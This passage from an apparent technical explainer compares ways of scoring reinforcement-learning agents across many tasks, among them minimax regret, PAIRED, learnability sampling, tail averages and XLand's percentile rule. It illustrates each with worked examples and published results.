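So and colleagues compared FGE with eight other methods, including FARR, on tasks such as driving, walking and flying in formation. They called a starting condition hard if no run of training on random conditions made it safe, but some other method did. On the simulated robots, FGE made over 50% more of the hard conditions safe than the next-best method did.

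The gains came from rare situations. On a circular road with two other cars, the agent occasionally had to overtake through a narrow gap. FGE trained on this situation far more often than the competing method VDS, whose agent crashed. For a hopping robot that could fall between two platforms, FGE eventually started a third of its training episodes near the gap.

Training against an adversary that always chose the worst condition for the current policy came second on hard conditions in three of five environments. It also failed on more of the conditions that random training could handle than any other method did. So and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

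They then removed parts of FGE on the driving task. Without exploration, the policy handled far fewer hard conditions. Removing rehearsal reduced that number less, but training became unstable and the policy failed on more of the easy conditions. Replacing the classifier with a model of how densely the known-safe tasks are spread also hurt performance. A standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped random training slightly, but not nearly enough to match FGE.

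FGE's biggest limitation is that it assumes deterministic dynamics. If outcomes are random, a single lucky success would put a task on the trusted list permanently. The theory behind the rehearsal list also relies on assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy, so it doesn't guarantee that training will settle on a good policy.

### When a filter removes the wrong task

A filter based on past results can change the ranking of policies. Suppose a tester has only P and Q, and keeps a task if at least one of them scores 0.7 or more on it. Neither does on E, so E goes the same way as F:

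| Tasks kept | P's worst score | Q's worst score | Maximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| A to E | 0.1 | 0.6 | Q |
| A to D | 0.9 | 0.7 | P |

Removing E may be right if it is impossible at that level, but if a policy that nobody has trained yet could score 0.9 on E, filtering it out hides P's one serious weakness.

So and colleagues count a starting condition as feasible only if at least one of the tested methods, including the cut-down versions of FGE, made it safe in some run, so FGE's safety rate depends on which other methods were tested. Suppose 1,000 conditions are truly feasible, FGE handles 600 of them, and no other tested method handles any of the rest. FGE's safety rate is then 100%. If a new method handled another 300, FGE's rate would fall to 67% and its worst-task score from 1 to 0, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Comparisons between methods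 are more reliable because all the rates share the same denominator, so FGE's lead over the other methods is better evidence than its nearly complete coverage.

Testers can mistake a feasible task for an impossible one. Corrado and colleagues trained agents to control six simulated robots, and none of the four rival methods for choosing training tasks made any progress on Ant, a four-legged walker. Their own method gave Ant 40% to 70% of training attempts for the first 50 million steps, and solved it. A tester who had tried only the other four methods would have classified Ant as infeasible.

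Even a correct filter can cause harm if impossible tasks occur in use. The robot that FARR trains to fetch the bowl will try every time, even when the bowl is in the locked cabinet, and incur the penalty for failing. On the icy road, no policy can avoid the crash, but braking hard would make it less severe. A score that counts only whether the car crashed can't reward braking, so a developer who cares about severity should keep the task and score the outcomes by how bad they are.

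### Setting tasks aside for later

*Hard Tasks First* (Corrado et al., 2024) takes the more cautious approach of postponing tasks that seem impossible. The method first trains on a small group of unsolved tasks with the lowest current returns. When a task's return passes an upper threshold, the method counts the task as solved and adds the unsolved task with the lowest return. If a task's return is still below a lower threshold after a fixed number of steps, the method shelves the task as "unsolvable". In a second stage, it trains on all the shelved tasks equally.

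A wrong label then delays a task instead of removing it, and by the second stage the network may have learned something useful from the other tasks. A truly impossible task can still waste part of the second stage, but not all of training. The method also periodically resets key parts of the network to counter a bias towards simple solutions. It significantly improved performance on difficult versions of Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark.

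Corrado and colleagues got worse results when they tested an adapted version. Their training algorithm discards old data after each update, so they left out the resets and let solved tasks return to the active group if performance dropped. On several hard tasks, such as picking up and placing an object, performance collapsed soon after the method marked the task as solved and switched to others, and the agent had to relearn the task, sometimes repeatedly. The original version stores old attempts and keeps learning from them, which should reduce this forgetting. The "solved" label also led to these collapses, so they are little evidence against setting aside tasks that seem impossible.

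## Does measuring regret solve the problem?

Methods such as FARR and FGE have to estimate which tasks are feasible. Regret, the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own, makes this unnecessary in principle. On task F every policy scores 0, so every policy's regret is 0 − 0 = 0. The best achievable score on the other five tasks is 1, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | F | Largest regret |
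|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Untrained | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, so Q wins again. The untrained policy, which tied with P and Q under maximin, now comes last.

Regret also handles tasks that are possible but on which even the best policy rarely succeeds. In the corridor where the agent slips on half its steps, the best policy succeeds 3% of the time, so no policy's regret there can exceed 0.03. P's rank is still determined by its failure on E.

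Regret also doesn't depend on where a task's zero is set. Giving every policy an extra point on E switched maximin's choice from Q to P, but it doesn't change regret, because the best achievable return rises by a point too. Regret still depends on the units, because multiplying one task's rewards by ten multiplies every regret on that task by ten.

### A policy that nobody chooses

Dennis and colleagues trace minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951, a year after Wald's book appeared. The standard objection is that adding a third policy can change the ranking of the first two, even if nobody would choose the third. Suppose a developer has policies R and S, and then someone adds T:

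| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Largest regret without T | Largest regret with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| T | 0 | 1.0 | – | 0.6 |

Without T, the best score on task 2 is 0.6 and the rule picks R. T raises the best score to 1.0, which adds 0.4 to the regret of both R and S on that task. The rule now picks S, although R and S behave as before. The average and maximin don't have this problem, because they score each policy independently of the others.

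One reply is that T shows a score of 1.0 was possible on task 2, so R was further from the best than it seemed. And if "best achievable" covers every policy the agent could run, T was part of the comparison before anyone trained it. This works as a definition, but researchers rarely know the best achievable return. If they use the best return found so far, a new record on one task can change the ranking of existing policies, even though those policies are the same as before.

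### How PAIRED estimates regret

Dennis and colleagues built a training method on Savage's rule and called it PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three neural networks. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants, the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same tasks, and the adversary designs the tasks. In the maze study, each round has four steps:

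1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents earn 0 and so does the adversary. The adversary earns the most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, because faster successes earn more. The antagonist earns 0.91 if it finishes a maze in a tenth of the step limit, and 0.19 if it needs nine tenths for a harder maze. If the protagonist fails at both, the adversary earns far more from the easier maze. Once the protagonist has learned that maze, the adversary has to find a harder one.

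When the two agents trained on the ordinary maze reward instead of regret, they learned to solve more complex mazes, perhaps because each agent's regret also depends on the other's luck. But the agents that Dennis and colleagues tested on new mazes trained on regret.

Taking the antagonist's highest return gives a closer estimate of what the best policy could earn, but when outcomes are random, that return can reflect luck rather than skill. Suppose the antagonist and protagonist both play perfectly, and each makes four attempts at a corridor where the best policy succeeds half the time. The antagonist has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The estimated regret therefore averages about 0.44, although the true regret is 0. The mazes don't have this problem because moves there always have the same result.

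Dennis and colleagues also prove that at equilibrium, when no network can gain by changing its behaviour alone, PAIRED's protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task. This guarantee is weak if the antagonist performs poorly. If the adversary and the antagonist also can't gain by changing their behaviour together, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy.

### When success and failure are far apart

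Another theorem in the paper gives conditions under which every minimax-regret policy succeeds on every task where success is possible. Each return must count as either a success or a failure, the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread within either group, and at least one policy must succeed on all of those tasks.

The policy that succeeds on every solvable task has a maximum regret below the gap, C. On a solvable task, this policy and the best possible policy both succeed, so their returns differ by less than C. On an impossible task both fail, and their returns again differ by less than C. A policy that fails a solvable task has a regret of at least C on that task, so it can't have the smallest maximum regret.

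Maximin and the average both lack this property. In the paper's examples, success means a return between 75 and 100, and failure means a return between −1 and 0. In the earlier two-environment example, maximin picks the policy that never succeeds. That policy's largest regret is 100 and the other policy's is 1, so minimax regret picks the other policy.

The average fails when one policy scores 75 on all five tasks and five others each score 100 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth, with each failing a different task. If the tasks are equally common, each uneven policy averages 80 and ranks above the steady one. Changing the task distribution doesn't help, because the mean score of the five uneven policies is 80 on every task, so at least one of them averages at least 80 under any distribution. Minimax regret selects the steady policy, whose largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of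 the others.

The maze reward doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The slowest success earns only 0.1 more than failure, while rewards for success range from 0.1 to almost 1. If the best possible policy earns 0.2 on a very long maze, failing that maze gives a regret of 0.2, but wasting a third of the step limit on a short maze gives a regret of 0.3. A minimax regret policy could therefore fail some solvable mazes to finish others faster. To get the theorem's guarantee, a designer would have to make the bonus for speed much smaller than the reward for arriving.

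### What PAIRED's agents learned

PAIRED's adversary began with short routes and few walls and gradually built longer mazes, while random placement and the maximin adversary showed no such progression. The progression probably explains why PAIRED did better on the hand-designed Labyrinth and Maze, which agents trained on random walls never solved. On the hopping robot, PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible even at full strength, and the resulting policies handled changes in mass and friction better.

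PAIRED's advantage over training on random mazes may depend on the training set-up. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, ran a newer implementation in which the two methods did about equally well. Agents trained only on random mazes solved a Labyrinth maze in 51% of attempts.

Impossible tasks can still stall PAIRED by leaving the adversary without a learning signal. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that filled the grid one cell at a time. The agents it trained solved mazes with routes of about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 for the usual design. This is probably because an untrained adversary of this type builds mostly impossible mazes. These all have zero regret, so the adversary can't learn which changes would make a maze more useful.

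### Estimates that follow the success rate

Many later methods do without an antagonist. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels, keeps a list of those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels on its list. Both rely on a value network, which predicts the return the agent will get from its current position. Two estimates of regret are common:

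- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, subtracts the value network's prediction, and averages the difference over the attempt.
- Positive value loss (PVL) averages how much better than predicted an attempt goes, counting the parts that go worse as zero.

Rutherford and colleagues checked both estimates on 2,500 levels for their simulated robot, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, when true regret should fall. PVL was so noisy that it gave levels the robot had already mastered as much priority as useful ones. The lists that the methods kept during training show the effect:

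| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| Highest p(1 − p) | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL are supposed to find levels with high regret, but the levels on their lists were easier on average than random ones.

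Rutherford and colleagues blame poor predictions from the value network, since the robot senses only the distances to nearby obstacles. If the agent always earns 1 on a level but the network predicts 0.6, MaxMC is 0.4, although the true regret is 0. On a solvable level that the agent has never solved, the highest return so far is 0. If the network also predicts 0, MaxMC is 0, although the true regret is 1.

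Regret itself worked well in this study, so the weak point is the estimate of regret. The failure-rate rule did well once the researchers excluded unsolvable levels, and it was then in effect exact regret, because the best policy always succeeds on a solvable level with deterministic dynamics.

### Training on half-solved levels

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimates with p(1 − p), a score they call learnability. This is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is on a given level.

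| Success rate p | Regret if the level is solvable | Learnability p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Regret and learnability differ most on solvable levels that the agent never solves. These levels rank highest by regret, but they score the same as impossible levels on learnability. Learnability therefore helps identify what the agent can learn next, but it does not guarantee how well the agent performs on its worst level.

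The algorithm is called Sampling For Learnability (SFL). For the simulated robot, it generates 5,000 random levels, runs the current policy on each for up to 2,000 steps, and keeps the 100 with the highest p(1 − p). The agent trains on these for 50 updates, and then SFL draws a new set. When four robots had to move around each other, PLR and ACCEL did no better than training on random levels, and SFL did better than all three. It also did best on the paper's tail-average test. On hand-designed grid mazes, most methods did about equally well.

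SFL only works when outcomes are deterministic and count as either success or failure. In a corridor with a slip probability of about 0.13, a perfect policy succeeds half the time, so the corridor keeps the maximum learnability score of 0.25 even though there is nothing left to learn and true regret is 0.

### A better estimate for harder levels

Mead and colleagues argue that PVL is a poor match for regret, since a hard level usually goes worse than predicted. Their own estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), starts from a lower bound. If V(s) is the current policy's true expected return from state s, and the dynamics are deterministic, then

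regret ≥ max over steps t of [rewards before step t + γᵗ · V(sₜ)] − V(s₀)

with the rewards discounted as usual. The best policy can repeat the agent's actions up to any step and then do at least as well as the current policy would from there. Suppose the expected return is 0.3 at the start and, ignoring discounting, 0.8 once the agent has fetched a key and reached a locked door. The regret is then at least 0.5, even if the agent wanders off and fails.

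MNA uses the value network's predictions for V and averages similar comparisons over the whole attempt. Because the network may predict success on an impossible level, MNA gives a score of 0 to any level the agent has never solved.

Mead and colleagues tested the estimates on ordinary mazes, on mazes with a locked door and a key, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Few random mazes require the key, so training has to find the ones that do. These are the average success rates on hand-designed test levels:

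| Training method | Mazes | Mazes with keys | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |

On mazes with keys, PLR with either of the older estimates did worse than training on random levels, and MNA raised PLR's success rate to 84%. PAIRED did extremely poorly on these mazes, because its antagonist trained on the same mazes as the protagonist and hadn't learned to use the key either. If neither agent can open the door, PAIRED's estimated regret is 0 for every maze that requires opening it.

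The result for ACCEL reversed in Sokoban, where MaxMC beat MNA by 51% to 21%. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since one unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, but many of the solvable ones are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may be better when hard levels make up a large share of the solvable ones. They didn't test this explanation, and it is too early to treat MNA as a general solution.

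The paper also introduces an adversary, DEGen, that builds each part of a level when the agent first sees it and immediately gets a reward for that part. Agents trained with DEGen and MNA on 13-by-13 levels solved 93% of the test mazes with keys. On 21-by-21 levels, DEGen's figure was 80%, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, all with MNA. But DEGen takes about four times as long to train.

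### Agents that learn the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares regret with average return on a different kind of failure, in which an agent is competent but pursues the wrong goal. A mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to that corner does almost as well as one that has learned to find the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the first mouse still navigates skilfully to the empty corner.

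If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Real training stops slightly short of the optimum, and if it stops within 0.01, the objective doesn't rule out the corner-seeking policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the share of unusual levels is no larger than the training error.

They also prove that minimax regret does rule it out. An adversary can choose only mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, and the corner-seeking policy has a large regret in those. A policy within 0.01 of the minimax regret optimum falls at most 0.01 short of the best achievable return on any mixture of levels from the set. This assumes that the agent sees the whole level and that the reward is correct even in unusual levels. Under maximin, the agent can still learn the wrong goal if some levels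 have a low best achievable return.

In the experiments, the share of unusual training levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the three environments and 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, when 1% of training levels were unusual, all the regret-based methods produced agents that found the cheese, and some methods still did at lower shares.

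The researchers could also calculate the exact best return on each level, and ACCEL was very robust in all three environments when it used this figure, even at a share of 1 in 100,000. When it instead used the highest return the agent had reached so far, it failed in the environment with keys and chests, where it did worse than random sampling. Agents in that environment trained mostly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, where hoarding keys was a good habit, and then faced levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent rarely opens many chests by chance when there are so few, so its highest return stays low and the estimated regret is too small on the levels that would correct the habit.

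Even when regret is measured exactly, training can't prioritize levels that never appear. When every original training level had the cheese in the corner, agents trained with ACCEL learned the right goal only if ACCEL's edits could move the cheese.

### Does training reach the equilibrium?

PAIRED's guarantee holds only at an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't show that training reaches one. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the proof treats the agent as choosing from a finite list of deterministic policies. Real agents and adversaries are neural networks, and training two networks against each other with gradients is often unstable.

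Their method, NCC, replaces the adversary's network with a list of probabilities over a fixed set of tasks. If yᵢ is the probability of task i, the adversary maximises

Σ yᵢ · regretᵢ + β · H(y)

where H(y) = −Σ yᵢ · log yᵢ is the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. The agent minimises the same quantity. The entropy term gives the adversary a single best answer, with yᵢ proportional to exp(regretᵢ/β). For policy P and β = 0.3, task E gets 79% of the training, D gets 5.5%, and the other four tasks get about 4% each. As β shrinks towards 0, E gets everything.

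If the adversary learns much faster than the agent, the method provably reaches a policy that small changes can hardly improve. This is the first convergence guarantee for this kind of training, but it is local, so a much better policy may exist elsewhere. It also applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the final one. For small tolerances, halving the tolerance can multiply the number of updates needed by 16.

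The version that Monette and colleagues tested departs from the theory. In most experiments, it keeps replacing low-scoring levels with new ones. It can also use learnability instead of regret, which removes the guarantee because the agent and the adversary no longer have opposite goals. NCC beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks. Its largest gain was on XLand-Minigrid, but only when it used learnability. On grid mazes, where the researchers could calculate true regret, the version that used regret was the most robust.

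They also extended learnability to tasks with graded returns. Variance alone isn't enough, because in some environments returns vary most on levels where the agent does very badly. Their score therefore multiplies the standard deviation of the returns on a level by a bell curve centred on the average return over all levels. A level whose mean return is two standard deviations from that average keeps about 14% of the weight it would have at the centre.

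### Regret that no policy can remove

Training can stall even with exact regret and perfect convergence. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other, and the agent can't tell them apart. The correct arm earns 1 and the wrong one −1. Choosing an arm by coin flip earns 0 on average in each maze, and no policy does better in both.

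The best policy for each maze always goes to the correct arm and earns 1. The coin flip therefore has a regret of 1 in both mazes, and no single policy can have a lower maximum regret.

If we add ordinary mazes, where the agent earns up to 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, a policy that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on them. Its largest regret is therefore still 1, the same as for a policy that solves them all. Minimax regret can't distinguish the two policies, just as maximin couldn't distinguish P and Q once F was on the list. At equilibrium, the adversary chooses each T-maze half the time and never chooses an ordinary maze, so the agent stops learning even though it could still improve.

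Beukman and colleagues refine the rule by applying it repeatedly. They first find a minimax regret policy and the tasks that its adversary uses. They then fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those tasks, remove the tasks from the adversary's options, and minimise the largest regret on the rest. They repeat this until no tasks remain. In the example, the agent first learns to flip a coin in the T-mazes and then learns to solve the ordinary mazes, which look different. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret on the earlier tasks unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the remaining ones.

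This resembles leximin applied to regret, but each round changes behaviour only in situations that the agent can tell apart from earlier ones. Behaviour fixed in earlier rounds can therefore keep regret on later tasks higher than it would otherwise be.

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is the training method based on this idea. It keeps several lists of levels and fills them one after another. When it trains on a later list, it updates the policy only on the parts of an attempt that could not have occurred on a level from an earlier list. It has no way to detect when training has reached an equilibrium, so it gives each list a fixed amount of training.

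One test was a game with 64 levers, where the correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. The adversary can hide the answer, and doing so multiplies the rewards by ten. Guessing then has a regret of about 19.7, while the largest possible regret with a visible answer is 2, so PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. On those levels, PLR and ReMiDi both guessed correctly about 1 time in 64, which is the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent always pulled the correct lever, but PLR's agent failed because it had hardly ever seen such levels.

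An entropy term like NCC's would keep some training on the ordinary mazes when the regrets are as close as 0.9 and 1, but it would have to be very strong to make a difference when they are 2 and 19.7.

In another test, simulated robots either had to walk forward or had to guess an arbitrary action that they couldn't observe, for a large reward or penalty. These are their average returns when they only had to walk, undisturbed:

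| Training method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLR with exact regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Training on the levels with the lowest return did about as badly as training on regret, since both methods concentrated on the guessing task.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no policy can remove. They note that stalling hasn't been a major problem in many existing benchmarks, where one policy can often do well on every level. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level, which is easy in these small games but may be impractical elsewhere. Inaccurate regret estimates have probably hidden the problem too, because they don't reliably identify the levels with the highest regret. If so, stalling will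 become more common as the estimates improve.

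## Do percentiles and tail averages work better?

Regret handles impossible tasks by comparing each score with the best achievable one, which researchers usually have to estimate. Percentiles and tail averages are simpler because they use the raw scores. They are based on a chosen share of the lowest scores instead of only the lowest one, so a single impossible task doesn't have to determine the result.

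### Discarding the worst tasks or averaging them

Call the chosen share α. The percentile criterion judges a policy by

percentile(π, α) = the largest y for which at least a share 1 − α of tasks score y or more

and the tail average is

tail(π, α) = the mean score over the worst share α of tasks

The percentile is the lowest score left after removing the worst-scoring fraction α of tasks. The tail average is the mean score on the removed tasks.

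When the impossible task F is included, P's scores in ascending order are 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and Q's are 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The median, or 50th percentile, is conventionally the midpoint of the third and fourth scores, which is 0.95 for P and 0.70 for Q. Both policies score lowest on E and F, which make up the worst third of the tasks, and their averages on those two are 0.05 for P and 0.30 for Q. P therefore ranks first by the median and Q ranks first by this tail average. The untrained policy ranks last by both measures, whereas under maximin it tied with P and Q.

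The choice of α matters as much as the choice of criterion:

| Share α | P's percentile | Q's percentile | P's tail average | Q's tail average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The percentile switches from Q to P at α = 1/3, and the tail average at α = 2/3.

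In the second row, the worst 25% of six tasks is one and a half tasks, so the second-worst task counts at half weight. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that takes care of such cases:

tail(π, α) = max over b of { b − (average shortfall below b) / α }

A task's shortfall is b minus its score if the score is below b, and 0 otherwise. For Q at α = 1/3, the best b is 0.6. Only F scores below that, with a shortfall of 0.6, so the average shortfall over the six tasks is 0.1. Dividing this by α gives 0.3, so the tail average is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The best b is always an α-percentile, so the same calculation gives both the percentile and the tail average.

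A percentile doesn't reflect how bad the scores below it are. If P's score on E fell from 0.1 to 0, its median would still be 0.95. Similarly, suppose two policies both score 0.8 on 96 tasks out of 100, but on the other four, one scores 0.7 and the other scores 0. Both have a 5th percentile of 0.8, but their tail averages at α = 5% are 0.72 and 0.16. The 5th percentile that revealed MuZero's failures on Atari also ignores the two lowest scores out of 57 games. Lobo and colleagues warn that where rare losses can be huge, as in some investment portfolios, maximising a percentile can produce over-optimistic policies with disastrous worst outcomes.

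The tail average is never higher than the percentile at the same α, because it averages only the scores at or below that percentile. A good tail average therefore guarantees a good percentile, but the reverse doesn't hold.

### How wrong the forecast can be

The worst-task score is a lower bound on the average under every possible mixture of tasks. The tail average gives a higher bound for a smaller set of mixtures. If pᵢ is the probability of task i, then

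tail(π, α) = min over q of Σ qᵢ · sᵢ(π), where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ / α and the q's add up to 1

An adversary may change the task distribution, but it can't make any task more than 1/α times as common as before. This is a special case of a lemma by Lobo and colleagues. With six equally likely tasks and α = 1/3, the adversary can raise a task's probability from 1/6 to at most 1/2. It does best by giving E and F half the weight each, which produces the averages of 0.05 and 0.30.

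At α = 1, the adversary cannot change the weights, so the tail average is the ordinary average. As α shrinks, the adversary can concentrate more weight on the worst tasks. Once α is no larger than the probability of the worst task, the adversary can put all the weight on that task, and the tail average equals the minimum.

A developer can use this to choose α. If they think the forecast of the task mixture could be wrong by a factor of 20 for some tasks, they can set α = 5%. As long as the error is no larger than that, the policy's average in use will be at least its tail average. The bound doesn't cover tasks that the developer left out, because a task with a forecast probability of zero stays at zero for any α.

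### When impossible tasks fill the tail

The minimum requires only a list of tasks, while percentiles and tail averages also depend, sometimes heavily, on how common each task is. Suppose F accounts for 1% of attempts instead of a sixth, with the rest split equally among A to E. The average over the worst third then rises from 0.05 to 0.40 for P and from 0.30 to 0.62 for Q, while both worst-task scores stay at 0.

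If impossible tasks make up at least a share α of the distribution, both criteria are 0 for every policy, as in the first row of the table above. Greenberg and colleagues prefer the tail average to the minimum partly because some bad outcomes are unavoidable, such as deaths under certain medical treatments. But the tail average has the same weakness as the minimum if those cases fill the tail.

A smaller share of impossible tasks still changes what the criterion measures. If 3% of tasks are impossible and α is 5%, three fifths of the tail consists of zeros. The rest comes from the possible tasks with the lowest scores, which make up only 2% of all tasks, so the criterion is in effect much stricter than the developer intended. Choosing α well therefore requires at least a rough idea of how many tasks are impossible.

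Lobo and colleagues propose mixing the tail average with the ordinary one:

(1 − λ) · average(π) + λ · tail(π, α)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the tail. An adversary now has to leave every task at least 1 − λ of its original probability, so impossible tasks can't determine the whole score. With α = 10% and λ = 0.5, P scores 0.33 and Q scores 0.28. Only the average breaks the tie, and P's failure on E counts no more than it would in an ordinary average. With α = 1/3, Q scores higher, with 0.43 to P's 0.36.

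### XLand's 51 numbers

Rather than choose a single α, Stooke and colleagues measured each agent by its normalised score at every whole percentile from the 0th (its worst game) to the 50th (the median). The point where these scores rise above zero shows roughly what share of games the agent can score in at all. They wanted agents that fail completely on as few tasks as possible, are competent on as many as possible, and have broad rather than narrow ability, and they argued that no single number captures all of this.

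An XLand task combines a landscape, a game and a set of other players. In the formal definition, an agent's performance on a game is its average return over landscapes, against whichever players and opposing goals lower that average most. So the measure keeps the worst case for opponents and uses percentiles only across games. The researchers then divide this performance by an estimate of the best achievable performance, which they take from the best mixture of agents trained so far. When training produces stronger agents, the estimate rises, and an older agent's score can fall even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

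One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 percentiles and better at one or more. By this rule, P and Q are both better than the untrained policy, but neither is better than the other. Q leads by 0.6 to 0.1 at the 25th percentile, and P leads by 0.9 to 0.7 at the 40th. Ranking them would require deciding how much a point at the 25th percentile is worth compared with a point at the 40th, which the rule leaves open by design.

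Because a tail average is the mean of all the percentiles up to α, an agent that the rule ranks above another also has at least as high a tail average for every α up to 50%, apart from small differences between whole percentiles. But the rule compares sorted scores rather than scores on the same task, so an agent that scores 0.2 and 0.9 on two tasks ranks above one that scores 0.9 and 0.1, despite being far worse on the first task.

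Stopping at the median keeps specialists from ranking highly. An agent that plays 40% of the games perfectly and scores 0 on the rest has a score of 0 at all 51 percentiles from 0 to 50, the same as an agent that never scores. An agent that scored 0.01 on every game would rank above it. This ranking follows from the preference for breadth, though few people would choose the agent that scores 0.01 for any practical purpose.

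The percentiles also depend on which games the researchers put in the test set. Random sampling could have missed much of the variety in XLand, so they included equal numbers of games at different levels of competitiveness and balance between players. The final set has 1,678 combinations of landscape and game, each with seven possible co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. A 10th percentile on this set describes performance on the researchers' chosen mixture, which may differ from any mixture an agent would meet elsewhere.

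### Choosing agents by their percentiles

The percentiles affected which agents survived, but they didn't enter the gradient. Each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which raised its expected return on its own changing mixture of tasks. A filter chose those tasks by running the agent and a random policy ten times each on every candidate. It accepted a task if the agent rarely scored very highly but usually beat the random policy, and if the random policy did badly. It rejected impossible tasks because the agent couldn't beat the random policy on them.

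The researchers trained a population of agents side by side and compared them from time to time on a separate validation set. When one agent beat another under the percentile rule, they replaced the loser with a copy of the winner and slightly changed the copy's settings, including the thresholds in its task filter. If neither was better, both continued. It is useful here that the rule leaves some pairs unranked, because agents with different strengths can coexist.

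In practice, the researchers compared agents on fewer than the full 51 numbers. They trained five generations of agents, and each after the first began by learning to imitate the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, they compared agents by participation, the share of tasks on which an agent earned any reward. These agents practised achieving a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged exploration. From the third generation on, the researchers compared only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. A partial ranking wasn't enough to choose a single best agent to teach each new generation, so they picked the one with the highest participation in the first two generations and the highest 10th percentile after that.

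| Test results | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the test set uses a fixed group of older agents as its reference, and the final agent beat them on more than half of the games.

The minimum would have shown none of this progress, because the worst score was 0 for every generation. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks on which no agent ever scored and found that people couldn't solve them either. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. Once they removed these tasks, the final agent scored on every remaining one, although a single rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count as scoring.

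The 10th percentile worked because only about 5% of the test tasks were impossible. The 5th percentile would have stayed at or near 0 throughout, and so would the average over the worst 5%. If 15% of the tasks had been impossible, the 10th percentile would have failed too.

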